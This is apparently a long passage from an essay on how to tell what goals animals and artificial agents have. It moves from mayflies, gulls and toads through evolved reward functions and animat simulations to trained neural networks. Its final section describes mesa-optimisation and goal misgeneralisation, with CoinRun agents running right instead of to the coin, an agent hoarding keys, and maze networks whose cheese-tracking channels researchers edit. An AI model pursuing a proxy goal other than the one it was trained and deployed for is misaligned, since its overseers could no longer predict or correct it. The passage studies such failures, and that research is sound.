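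If polarised light is the cue, the mayfly may be looking for water or for light of that kind. Kriska and colleagues say that the road "deceived" the mayflies, which assumes they were looking for water. Some other water insects leave soon after landing on an unsuitable surface. If the mayflies had left after touching the dry asphalt, that would have supported the assumption by showing that the light was not enough for them, but none of the six species did. Kriska and colleagues suggest that the visual cue may have been strong enough to suppress the other senses, in which case the mayflies could still have been looking for water.

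But once the mayflies had finished swarming and were settling for the night, they landed on all the materials about equally. So we can conclude at most that polarised light guides them while they are reproducing, not that they like it in general.

### Eggs that are too large

Asphalt reflects polarised light more evenly than a rippling stream, and Kriska and colleagues think it may attract mayflies more than the stream does. They call the asphalt a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one. The term comes from the study of birds, some of which will choose to sit on an egg larger than any their species lays.

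Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, gave a general explanation for such responses in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948). He argued that an innate response depends on a few "sign stimuli" and that the animal ignores everything else its senses pick up. Herring gulls, for example, sat just as readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs, but the eggs' shape mattered.

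His pupil Gerard Baerends extended this work with about two hundred fake eggs, including square and giant ones. He and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen, size and shape mattered to the gulls far more than colour or spots, and no bird tried to retrieve a flat egg. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, explains that Baerends's group offered gulls pairs of dummies to choose between. The choice reveals a preference, whereas a gull with only one egg may sit on it for lack of an alternative.

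A bird that prefers a giant egg may want a large rounded object, or it may want an egg and treat size as a good sign of one. Either way, it isn't looking for an egg exactly like its own. If larger eggs tended to hatch into stronger chicks, and no bird ever met a giant one, selection could not have set an upper limit on the size birds prefer. Similarly, a mayfly looking for water might well go wherever the light looks most like light from water.

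Tinbergen also warned that a highly motivated animal will respond to dummies it would otherwise reject. We therefore can't tell from Gwynne and Rentz's four bottles whether a male beetle would choose a bottle over a female.

Another of his examples separates what an animal can detect from what it acts on, as we did for the robot that fetched plastic balls. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase paper butterflies equally eagerly whatever colour the paper is. They strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers, so they can evidently see colour, although Tinbergen at first thought they were colour-blind. Since a male doesn't use colour when he is courting, his goal can't be a female of the right colour, but he might still want a female and not treat colour as evidence of one.

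### Which moving shapes a toad treats as prey

Jörg-Peter Ewert moved black shapes around common toads against a white background and counted how often the toads turned toward each shape. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* (Ewert), he reports that a stripe moving lengthwise, which his laboratory called a "worm", makes a toad turn and snap. The same stripe moving broadside, an "antiworm", can make it freeze. The response depends on whether the stripe moves along or across its length, so a horizontal stripe becomes an antiworm if it moves up or down. Young toads make this distinction as soon as they leave the water, before they have caught any prey.

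"Small, dark and moving" is therefore too broad a description of what a toad snaps at, since both stripes have the same size and colour. "Worm" is too narrow, because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move lengthwise. The target could still be described either as food or as small things that move lengthwise, so the dispute about the frog arises again, with a better description of the stimulus.

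Ewert also found cells in the toad's brain that fire rapidly just before it turns toward a worm-like stripe and barely respond to an antiworm. When the layer containing these cells is electrically stimulated, the toad tries to catch prey that isn't there. Another region normally inhibits the cells, and after damage to it, the toad treats every moving object as prey and no longer flees. These findings show how the toad's brain distinguishes the two stripes, but not whether the cells' activity means "food" or "something moving lengthwise".

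A learning experiment comes closer to answering this. Hand-fed toads become less selective and may try to catch shapes they would otherwise ignore or avoid. If an experimenter then inactivates a part of the brain involved in learning, the original selectivity returns. Getting food has changed what the toad snaps at, as we would expect if it was after food all along. But feeding may only have weakened the toads' usual inhibition, since they respond to prey, non-prey and predator-like shapes alike, whereas Dretske's dog learned particular new signs of its dinner.

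### Selectors inside the animal

The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term *vicarious selectors* for inner mechanisms that choose among options in place of natural selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains the idea with taste. Without taste, animals that ate poisonous berries would die, leaving only those that happened not to eat them. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a bitter, poisonous berry and survives.

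Campbell thought that these selectors form a hierarchy, in which newer ones anticipate what older ones would select. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn before the thorn does serious damage. An animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine walking into it can avoid the pain as well.

Taste seems to give an animal goals of its own. The mechanisms that reject the berry are in the animal's mouth and brain, and they would still reject it if natural selection stopped. A physical duplicate of the animal would also spit the berry out. Winning asked for a standard that a system itself enforces, and taste appears to be one.

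The objection is that a vicarious selector is only a substitute, and we judge a substitute by how well it does the original's job. Some sweet fruits are poisonous, and Heylighen calls eating one an inadequate action, which it would not be if sweetness were the standard. He adds that selection removes organisms that make such errors systematically and refines vicarious selectors over time. On this view, fitness remains the standard, and taste is usually a reliable way to meet it.

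However, selection corrects a population over generations, not individual animals. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road never finds out that they dried up. Fitness explains why she has her standard, and may predict how her species will change if roads persist, but nothing in her compares her behavior to the number of young she had.

A person who sweetens her tea with saccharin shows how we could decide some cases. The taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sugar supplies energy, and saccharin supplies almost none. She knows this and still wants it, so it would be odd to say that she is failing to get energy. Her goal is the sweetness. She has the information that would correct a mistake, and it makes no difference to her choice. The mayfly may have no such information, so her persistence doesn't show that polarised light is all she wants. (In simulations, programmers can evolve inner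 standards of this kind as reward functions and follow them through every generation.)

### When the selectors disagree

The digger wasp Tinbergen studied hunts honeybees to feed her larvae, and uses a different sense at each step. She hovers near any moving object of about the right size, including a stone hanging from a thread, but leaps at it only if it smells of honeybee. She will seize a stick that carries the scent, but she won't sting it, probably because it feels wrong. While searching, she ignores the smell of a hidden bee less than 5 cm away, yet she can use smell to find a bee she has killed and dropped.

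No single step of the wasp's hunt responds to bees as such, but together the steps exclude almost everything else. Anyone who studied only the hovering would say the wasp was after small moving objects. Given the whole hunt, it is much better to say that the wasp is after bees, which fits Bennett's idea that a goal should unify behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. The mayflies on the road seem to have had only one effective check, so their behaviour is consistent with more possible goals.

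The wasp stings only when all her selectors match, but a gull's selectors can trigger conflicting behaviors. Herring gulls throw red objects out of their nests, for reasons nobody had explained when Tinbergen wrote. When he gave one a red egg of normal size and shape, it repeatedly began to sit down but broke off to peck at the egg. If it managed to sit, the feel of the egg outweighed its color and the gull settled. Similarly, a duck may run to rescue a chick of another species when it hears the chick's distress call, then kill the chick when it sees the markings.

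If the gull's real goal were whichever response wins, the gull could never fail to act on it. We could instead rank the selectors and let the highest one decide. Heylighen suggests something like this for people. He compares the contributions of many partly independent selectors to a discussion that ends when the person consciously adopts a goal. The gull shows no sign of such a discussion. Tinbergen held that an innate response is to the releasing feature and not to the object that carries it, which suggests that the gull has two tendencies and no overall goal for this egg.

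### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Sitting on eggs and clearing the nest may both help a gull raise young, so the two tendencies could serve the same purpose even when they interfere with each other. *Meiotic drive* is a deeper conflict. An animal usually has two copies of each gene, and each copy normally gets into half of its sperm or eggs. A driving gene gets into more than half of the offspring, often by disabling the sperm that lack it. A well-known example in house mice is a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A male with one copy can pass it to 90% or more of his young, but embryos with two copies often die, and males that survive with two are sterile.

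Suppose a normal male mouse fathers ten pups, and five of them inherit a particular one of his two copies of a gene. If that copy drives, so that 90% of his pups inherit it, but also reduces the number of pups he fathers by a fifth, he fathers eight pups and about seven carry it. Such a gene can spread even though males that carry it have fewer pups.

This is a problem for anyone who says that a selector inside an animal is subordinate to fitness, because they must specify whose fitness. Neander's definition refers to the reproductive success of the organism's ancestors, so disabling rival sperm is not a function of the driving gene. Artiga's conditions refer to individuals that reproduce more than others, so the same history of selection gives different results depending on what counts as an individual. If the individuals are mice, disabling sperm is again not the gene's function, but if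 they are copies of genes, it is.

The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose, which means that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. This kind of conflict, in which some of an organism's genes gain by harming the rest, removes that unity and makes the organism more like a group whose members want different things than like one agent.

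Applying the condition strictly would exclude too much. A male mouse with a driving gene still looks for food and hides from owls, which benefits nearly all his genes. The conflict is confined to his sperm. Resistance also tends to evolve, because most of his other genes leave fewer copies when he has fewer pups, and selection can favour any that suppress the driver. It seems better to say that the mouse has unity of purpose in all but a few respects.

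Even complete unity would not identify the animal's goal. If all of a mayfly's traits contributed to her ancestors' reproduction, she satisfies Okasha's condition, but we still don't know whether she is looking for water or for polarised light.

### Whether a snap is a miss

By changing one feature at a time, experimenters can find out which ones an animal responds to. It is harder to find out whether a response is a mistake, even when the animal stops responding. A toad that keeps seeing the same worm-like dummy eventually ignores it, though a slightly different dummy can bring back the full response. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that ignoring a repeated stimulus may save toads from repeatedly going after leaves in the wind. Ewert classes this as a form of learning that does not depend on associating the dummy with a result, so we can't infer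 that the toad stopped because it got no food.

Tinbergen describes better evidence from a cichlid fish. A male that grew up alone would court a silvery ball, while males that grew up among their own kind courted only live females, not even lifelike models. Their experience with other fish had made them more selective. This suggests that courtship was never aimed only at silvery things, though we can't tell from it what the male that had never met a female was seeking when he courted the ball.

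Ewert's toads also make what looks like an undeniable miss. When a black stripe moves lengthwise across a white background, a toad snaps at the front end, where a real worm's head would be. When a white stripe moves across a black background, the toad snaps at the back end and usually closes its mouth behind the stripe. Ewert explains that in both cases the toad aims at the edge where light changes to dark, which is the front of a black stripe and the back of a white one. With the white stripe, the toad missed if it was after food, or even the stripe, but aimed well if it was after that edge.

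## Simulated evolution of agents with goals

Programmers who evolve agents inside a computer write the rule that selects which agents reproduce. They can inspect every connection in the agents that result, and they can rerun the whole history from another starting point. Biologists don't know exactly why some ancestral toads left more young than others, haven't traced every cell between a toad's eye and its tongue, and can't rerun the toad's evolution.

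An exact rule applies even to cases that never arise. Suppose a simulation of the berry yard scores robots by checking whether each object they deliver is a ripe berry, ignoring its colour. The rule implies that a robot would score nothing for delivering a red ball, even if no red ball ever appears in the simulation. This selector therefore rewards delivering ripe berries rather than red things, a distinction that is much harder to draw for natural selection. It remains open whether the robots' goal is the same as the selector's.

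### Inheriting a standard

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated organism had an *action network*, which chose its movements, and an inherited *evaluation network*, which rated its situation and replaced the reward function an engineer would otherwise write. Learning changed the action network so that the organism repeated actions that had improved the rating. The evaluation network stayed fixed from birth, so only mutation and selection could change what the organisms rated highly.

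An organism that rated danger highly would learn to seek it and would probably die young. One that rated food highly would learn to find it, and could leave offspring that also rated food highly. The evaluation network is therefore a vicarious selector, like an animal's sense of taste.

Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both evolution and learning than with either alone. A plausible explanation is that organisms that only learn rely on ratings that selection has never tested, so they may become very good at the wrong things, while those that can't learn have to be born with the right response to everything they will meet.

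They also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. A long run can help show which inherited features selection is protecting. Mutation alters all the genes, but selection removes harmful changes, so the genes that matter most change most slowly. If the genes for the evaluation network hardly changed while those for the newborn's action network drifted, selection would be protecting what the organisms rated highly. The opposite pattern would suggest that the organisms acted well from birth and that their ratings no longer mattered much and could drift. Such a population might go on approaching food even though its evaluation networks rated food as bad, as long as learning was too slow to undo the inborn behaviour within a lifetime. We would then have to decide whether the organisms' goals lay in their ratings, which no longer guided much of their behaviour, or in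 the behaviour itself.

### Rewarding a drink when only meals count

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a more general account of how a selector's rule relates to an agent's reward function. They take the agent's design, the range of environments it might live in and the fitness function as given. An *optimal reward function* is then the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness on average:

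r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a whole life in which the agent learns from the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness it achieves in that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

In the first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their locations stay the same throughout the agent's life but differ from one life to the next. Each time the agent eats, it is fed for one step and its fitness goes up by one. Drinking doesn't increase its fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

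The agent uses a standard method called Q-learning. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, revises these estimates as it goes, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

Singh and colleagues did not evolve the reward function. They tried 3,240 of them, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured the average fitness over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

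| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function receives 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty, although its fitness is the same either way. Many reward functions led to more meals than the best one that ignored thirst, and all of them penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer but made them spend so much time on water that they ate too little.

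The penalty helps because it gives the agent earlier feedback. An agent rewarded only for eating has to drink, find food and eat before it gets any sign that drinking helped. With the penalty, its reward improves as soon as it drinks. Water is useful in every version of this world, so it makes sense to build its value into the reward function and leave the agent to learn where the water is.

Another experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. If the agent opened a closed box with food in it, it had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did during those steps could add to its fitness.

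The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open, as it is for one step after the agent opens it, and −0.05 otherwise. This difference led the agent to practise opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it began eating at close to its full rate, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

### Goals that make up for limits

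The gap can be much larger than this. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a simulated bird on a 3-by-3 grid where each row is a dead-end corridor. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans its movements using a model built from experience, but the model can't record which corridors the bird recently found empty.

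A bird that planned with a reward only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The planning bird got stuck because its model predicted food wherever it had found food before. The best reward function found gave a weight of 0.147 to being fed and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. A bird with this reward function had the same faulty model, but it kept searching the corridors and ate 408.7 worms.

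Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such gaps come from the agent's limits. They tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that can't plan at all moves at random, so its reward function makes no difference. No worm on this grid is more than eight steps of planning away, and a bird that could plan that far did as well as possible with a reward for worms alone. At planning depths in between, adding a reward for novelty helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

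This is the only one of Singh and colleagues' five experiments in which they removed the limit completely and found that the advantage disappeared. They conjecture that the same holds in general. They also quote a related argument by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by aiming directly at having as many descendants as possible. On this argument, evolution has a reason to make animals value food and sex only because animals lack this understanding.

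The best inner reward depends on the agent's limits. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a dark room covered two adjoining squares, and the bird couldn't tell which one it was in. A bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function strongly penalised being where the model predicted poorly, so the bird avoided the room and took the long way round. It then ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best bird that avoided the room from the start.

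These inner rewards differ from the additions that Ng and colleagues described, which leave the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that those additions can speed up learning but can't permanently change what a successful learner ends up doing. The bird in the corridors needs a permanent change, because with its faulty model, the best plan for getting worms gets it stuck.

### Whether the selector's goal is the agent's

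In the corridors, a selector that counts worms would quickly discard birds that sought only worms and keep birds that mostly sought novelty. We therefore can't assume that a selector produces agents whose goal is its criterion, even when we know the criterion exactly and the search for good agents succeeds.

The inner reward that will do best also cannot be worked out from the fitness function and the environment alone. In the planning experiment, both stayed the same, but birds that planned a few steps ahead benefited from a reward for novelty and those that planned eight steps ahead did not.

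Those who think selection fixes goals can reply that the bird is rewarded for novelty because this leads it to worms, so novelty is only a means and worms are the goal. But searching, worms and fitness all help explain why that reward function did best. As with the frog, we still need a reason to pick one of them as the bird's goal.

The empty boxes are a reason to look for the agent's goals inside the agent. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent gained no fitness, so it achieved nothing by the selector's rule, but by its own reward function it was doing better than an agent that left the boxes alone. It learned by comparing each result with the reward, never with fitness. If food had never appeared, nothing would have taught it to stop opening boxes. Like taste, a reward function that drives learning seems to be a standard that the system enforces. It also passes the duplicate test, since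 an agent with the same program would learn the same way even if someone had typed in the reward function by hand.

But we can't simply read what an agent wants from its reward function. The table for the hungry-thirsty world suggests that the agent wants to avoid thirst, and if we removed the food, it would indeed learn to stay by the water. If we then put the food back and let the agent eat while thirsty, it would get 1.0 for each meal eaten while thirsty and only 0.5 for each other meal, so it would do best to stay by the food and never drink again. In the original world, an agent was rarely both fed and thirsty, so the reward for that state had little effect on fitness. The search could leave an odd value there, which would show up only when the world changed.

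We could also say that the agent seeks the reward signal itself and that food and water are means to it. No action in these simulated worlds could raise the signal directly, so both descriptions fit everything the agent did.

Whether a goal comes from within an agent also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. Singh and colleagues call this seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's reward signals come from inside it, for example from its dopamine system. In their revised diagram, a larger organism contains both the part that makes decisions and a "critic" that produces the reward. The goal then comes from within the organism but from outside the part that learns to pursue it.

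### Thirteen ways to catch a block

All these agents contain a reward function because a programmer gave them a place for one. Many evolved agents have no such part, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks develop something similar. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) examines what it could mean for agents made of only a few switches to have goals.

An *animat* is a simulated animal. Each animat in this simulation moves left and right along the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, while blocks fall diagonally toward it, one at a time. It has to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. Its fitness is the number of blocks it correctly catches or avoids.

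Each animat has up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The hidden elements link the sensors to the motors and can serve as memory. A sensor switches on when any part of a block is above it, at any height. The two sensors are one square apart, so a small block never switches on both at once, but a large block directly overhead does. At other times a large block may switch on only one sensor, so the animat needs memory to tell the sizes apart and work out which way the block is moving.

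Albantakis describes 50 separate populations that began with no connections between the elements and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen of them produced animats that dealt with every block correctly. In six of the thirteen, the animats had recurrent connections, so signals could loop back to elements they had already passed through. In the other seven, signals only travelled forward from sensors to motors.

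We could describe any of the thirteen animats as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and this description predicts the outcome of every trial. Albantakis objects that the description is also just the rule the experimenters wrote for selecting animats, so its accurate predictions don't show that anything in the animat corresponds to it.

One way to check is to measure what the animat's internal state reveals about its surroundings. She discusses a measure of representation:

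R = H(E : M | S)

R is the information that the internal states M carry about chosen features of the environment E, such as a block's size, beyond what the sensors S already provide. A camera scores zero because it holds only its current input. In a similar task, R rose as animats evolved, but even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, less than the one bit needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. R is also limited as evidence of goals, because an observer has to choose the features in E, and the information in M may play no part in causing the animat's behavior.

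### A boundary inside the brain

Albantakis therefore looks for information that depends only on how the elements affect one another. For example, an element might switch on only if both of its inputs were on a moment earlier. The two inputs could have been in any of four states. If the element is on, only one of these is possible, and if it is off, three are. Its present state therefore limits what the inputs could have been, and it similarly limits what the elements it feeds into can do next. She calls this *intrinsic* information, because nobody has to decide what the inputs stand for.

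*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed to explain consciousness, adds a measure called Φ (phi) of how far a set of elements forms a single whole. To find Φ, we imagine cutting the set in two in every possible way and work out how much intrinsic information the least damaging cut would destroy. If a cut would destroy none, Φ is zero. Φ can be above zero only if every part both affects the rest of the set and is affected by it.

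A network in which signals only travel forward always has a Φ of zero, because nothing else in the network affects its first elements. A whole animat also has a Φ of zero, even if it has loops, because only the outside world affects its sensors and its motors affect nothing else inside it. But in one of the perfect animats with loops, two hidden elements affect each other and form a set with a Φ above zero. According to the theory, a real boundary lies around a set if its Φ is higher than that of any set that overlaps it.

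On this view, the pair of hidden elements is an entity with a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. The animat without loops is a "cascade of switches", and any boundary we draw around some of them is arbitrary. Both animats catch and avoid every block correctly, so we can't detect this difference from their scores. Albantakis concludes that we can't tell from a system's behavior whether goals mean anything to it, and have to examine what the system is instead.

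Many researchers reject integrated information theory as an account of consciousness, but they could still use Φ to describe how strongly the parts of a network depend on one another. The argument about boundaries also requires that the set with the highest Φ is a genuine unit and that a chain of switches is not. A skeptic could say that a chain of switches is just as much a unit if it moves around as one body and survives or disappears as one. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this disagreement, because a network without loops could in principle do any task given enough elements and time.

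Even if we accept the boundary, it oddly leaves out the sensors and motors, so the entity it picks out can neither detect a block nor move. If anything has the goal of catching blocks, it seems to be the whole animat, which isn't a unit according to the theory. The requirement is also easy to meet. Two switches that copy each other's state would meet it because they affect each other, though few people would think they have goals.

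We also can't tell from the boundary what the goal is. The pair might belong to a system that seeks small blocks, or to one that seeks anything that never switches on both sensors. In this world these are the same blocks, so the selection rule favored neither goal. Ohmura and colleagues' loops had the same limitation. Albantakis doesn't claim that the boundary identifies a goal. She estimates that the two elements could at most distinguish "this way" from "that way" and "same" from "different", and says that an animat would need an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals of its own.

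Evolution may still favour such loops. Animats evolved more integrated networks in a harder task, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis attributes this to the ability of loops to perform the same functions with fewer elements. Selecting agents only for how well they catch and avoid blocks could therefore produce agents with boundaries of their own.

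The thirteen populations with perfect scores had the same selector and the same world, but their mechanisms and strategies differed. If selection alone fixes an agent's goal, they all had the same goal, but if the goal depends on the agent's present organisation, their goals may have differed, and we would have to inspect each population to find out.

### Tracing an action back

An agent's goal can come from within even when its action does not, and the reverse is also possible. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti, Albantakis and colleagues (2019) measured how far an animat's movements depend on its internal state rather than on its current sensor input.

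The experimenters evolved 50 populations of animats for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. The baseline condition was the original task, with blocks of sizes 1 and 3. The one-sensor condition was the same task, but the animats had only one sensor. In the hard condition, they had both sensors but had to catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. The animats scored at least 80% in 49 of the baseline populations, 48 of the hard ones and only 11 of the one-sensor ones. For most comparisons, the experimenters used only those 11 populations from the one-sensor condition.

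For each movement, Juel and colleagues worked out which sensors and hidden elements had caused it one step earlier. They compared what happened with what the network would have done in other states, so a connection alone didn't count as a cause. For example, one animat moved right at steps 15 and 32. One sensor was off just before both movements, but this helped to cause only the second. Juel and colleagues then traced the causes of each cause in turn, until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 steps.

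In both more demanding conditions, the chains of causes lasted longer inside the animat and were more complex than in the baseline. Hidden elements made up a larger share of the causes only in the animats with one sensor. In the hard condition, the immediate causes of a movement were spread over more elements, but the balance between sensors and hidden elements was about the same as in the baseline.

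Removing a sensor made the animats' actions more "caused from within", probably because an animat with one sensor has to remember more to tell a small block from a large one. This is no reason to think that its goal is any more its own, since it evolved under the same rule as the baseline animats and had to catch the same blocks.

How much of a movement's cause lies within the animat also depends on how far back we trace the causes. A hidden element may be on at one step because a sensor was on twenty steps earlier. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the cause of a cause is always a cause itself, and they take the animat's boundary as given. Their causal chains also contain only events, such as an element switching on. The chains leave out the part of the animat that selection shaped, the wiring that turns those events into a movement, because it stays the same throughout the trial.

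## Goals in trained neural networks

The animats' wiring came from mutation and selection over thousands of generations, whereas engineers usually shape a neural network by training it. A program runs one network on a huge number of cases, measures how well it does, and nudges each connection in the direction that would have improved the result. The engineers write the measure, just as a simulation's programmers write its fitness rule. They therefore know exactly what training rewards, but the network may still end up pursuing something else.

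Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to show that something can be optimised without being an optimiser. People chose the cap's shape because it keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise anything. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to choose between possible networks. A network may also have its own criterion for choosing between possible outputs, which Hubinger and colleagues call its *mesa-objective*.

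A network has a mesa-objective only if it is an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies and scores them by an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions does both. Image classifiers generally do neither, and nor does a robot that finds berries just by turning toward red.

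On this definition, whether a network has a goal depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its behaviour is not enough to establish that it has one. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioural objective*, for the goal that a perfect observer would infer from behaviour. They accept that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

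"Risks from Learned Optimization" states that a trained network's mesa-objective is "determined entirely by its internal workings". Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does. This suggests that the goal is fixed from within, though one of the paper's examples leaves some room for doubt. In the example, an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. A network that scores plans by whether they reach a door would do exactly as well in training as one that scores them by whether they reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the two networks would go to different places, so they must differ internally.

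A network trained to navigate mazes might give a high score to anything tall, flat and red. Its internal workings determine where it will go in any maze, but we can still ask whether it is looking for doors and recognising them badly, or just looking for things with those features. Millikan and Neander disagreed in much the same way about what a frog's visual system represents.

### The coin at the end of the level

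In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but it seems to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

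An agent that always runs right will often hit a coin by accident, so the success rate alone can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent trained in the same way that got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent that just cycled at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed a coin, it carried on to the right. (Langosco and colleagues' agents did miss the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some slight effect on them.)

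The test rules out the claim that the agents would go to the coin wherever it was. It doesn't distinguish between running to the wall and running right, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right, which rules out the wall as its goal.

The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted how much reward was coming. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just in front of the wall, and its predictions did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have reached a different answer and expected the agent to stop at the wall.

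The experiment can't rule out that the agent wanted the coin and believed it was always further to the right. But the agent would have to keep that belief whatever the evidence, and attributing it to the agent lets us predict nothing beyond what we can predict from "it runs right". Dennett rejected attributing beliefs to a lectern for the same reason. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate a mesa-objective. The agent may have had only a well-developed habit of running right, with no search and no stored objective.

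Training would have produced the same network if the programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the spot by the wall and put a coin there as decoration, because every reward would have been the same. So someone who thinks selection fixes goals cannot show that the agent's goal was the coin just by pointing out that the reward rule mentions coins. The rule did specify what to reward when the coin was somewhere else, but that never happened in training, so this part of the rule could not affect the agent.

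A few such chances can change the result. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Agents trained this way went on to find coins anywhere in a level. In the berry yard, a few berries that ripened yellow might have been enough to stop the robots from relying on colour.

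In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent came to value keys beyond their use for opening chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. Singh and colleagues' best reward functions also rewarded steps on the way to food, but the experimenters had searched for those rewards. Here the agent developed a preference for keys even though it was rewarded only for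 opening chests.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inner workings of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

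Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. The network could therefore still go to cheese that was close in a straight line when the path to it was long. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

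About halfway through the network, its activity is laid out in 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of values. By looking at pictures of these channels, Mini and colleagues found eleven that were active wherever the cheese was. To check whether the network used them, they replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

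They then set one of 32,768 values to a large positive number. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though the edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and averaged the probabilities of the moves that led directly to each target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

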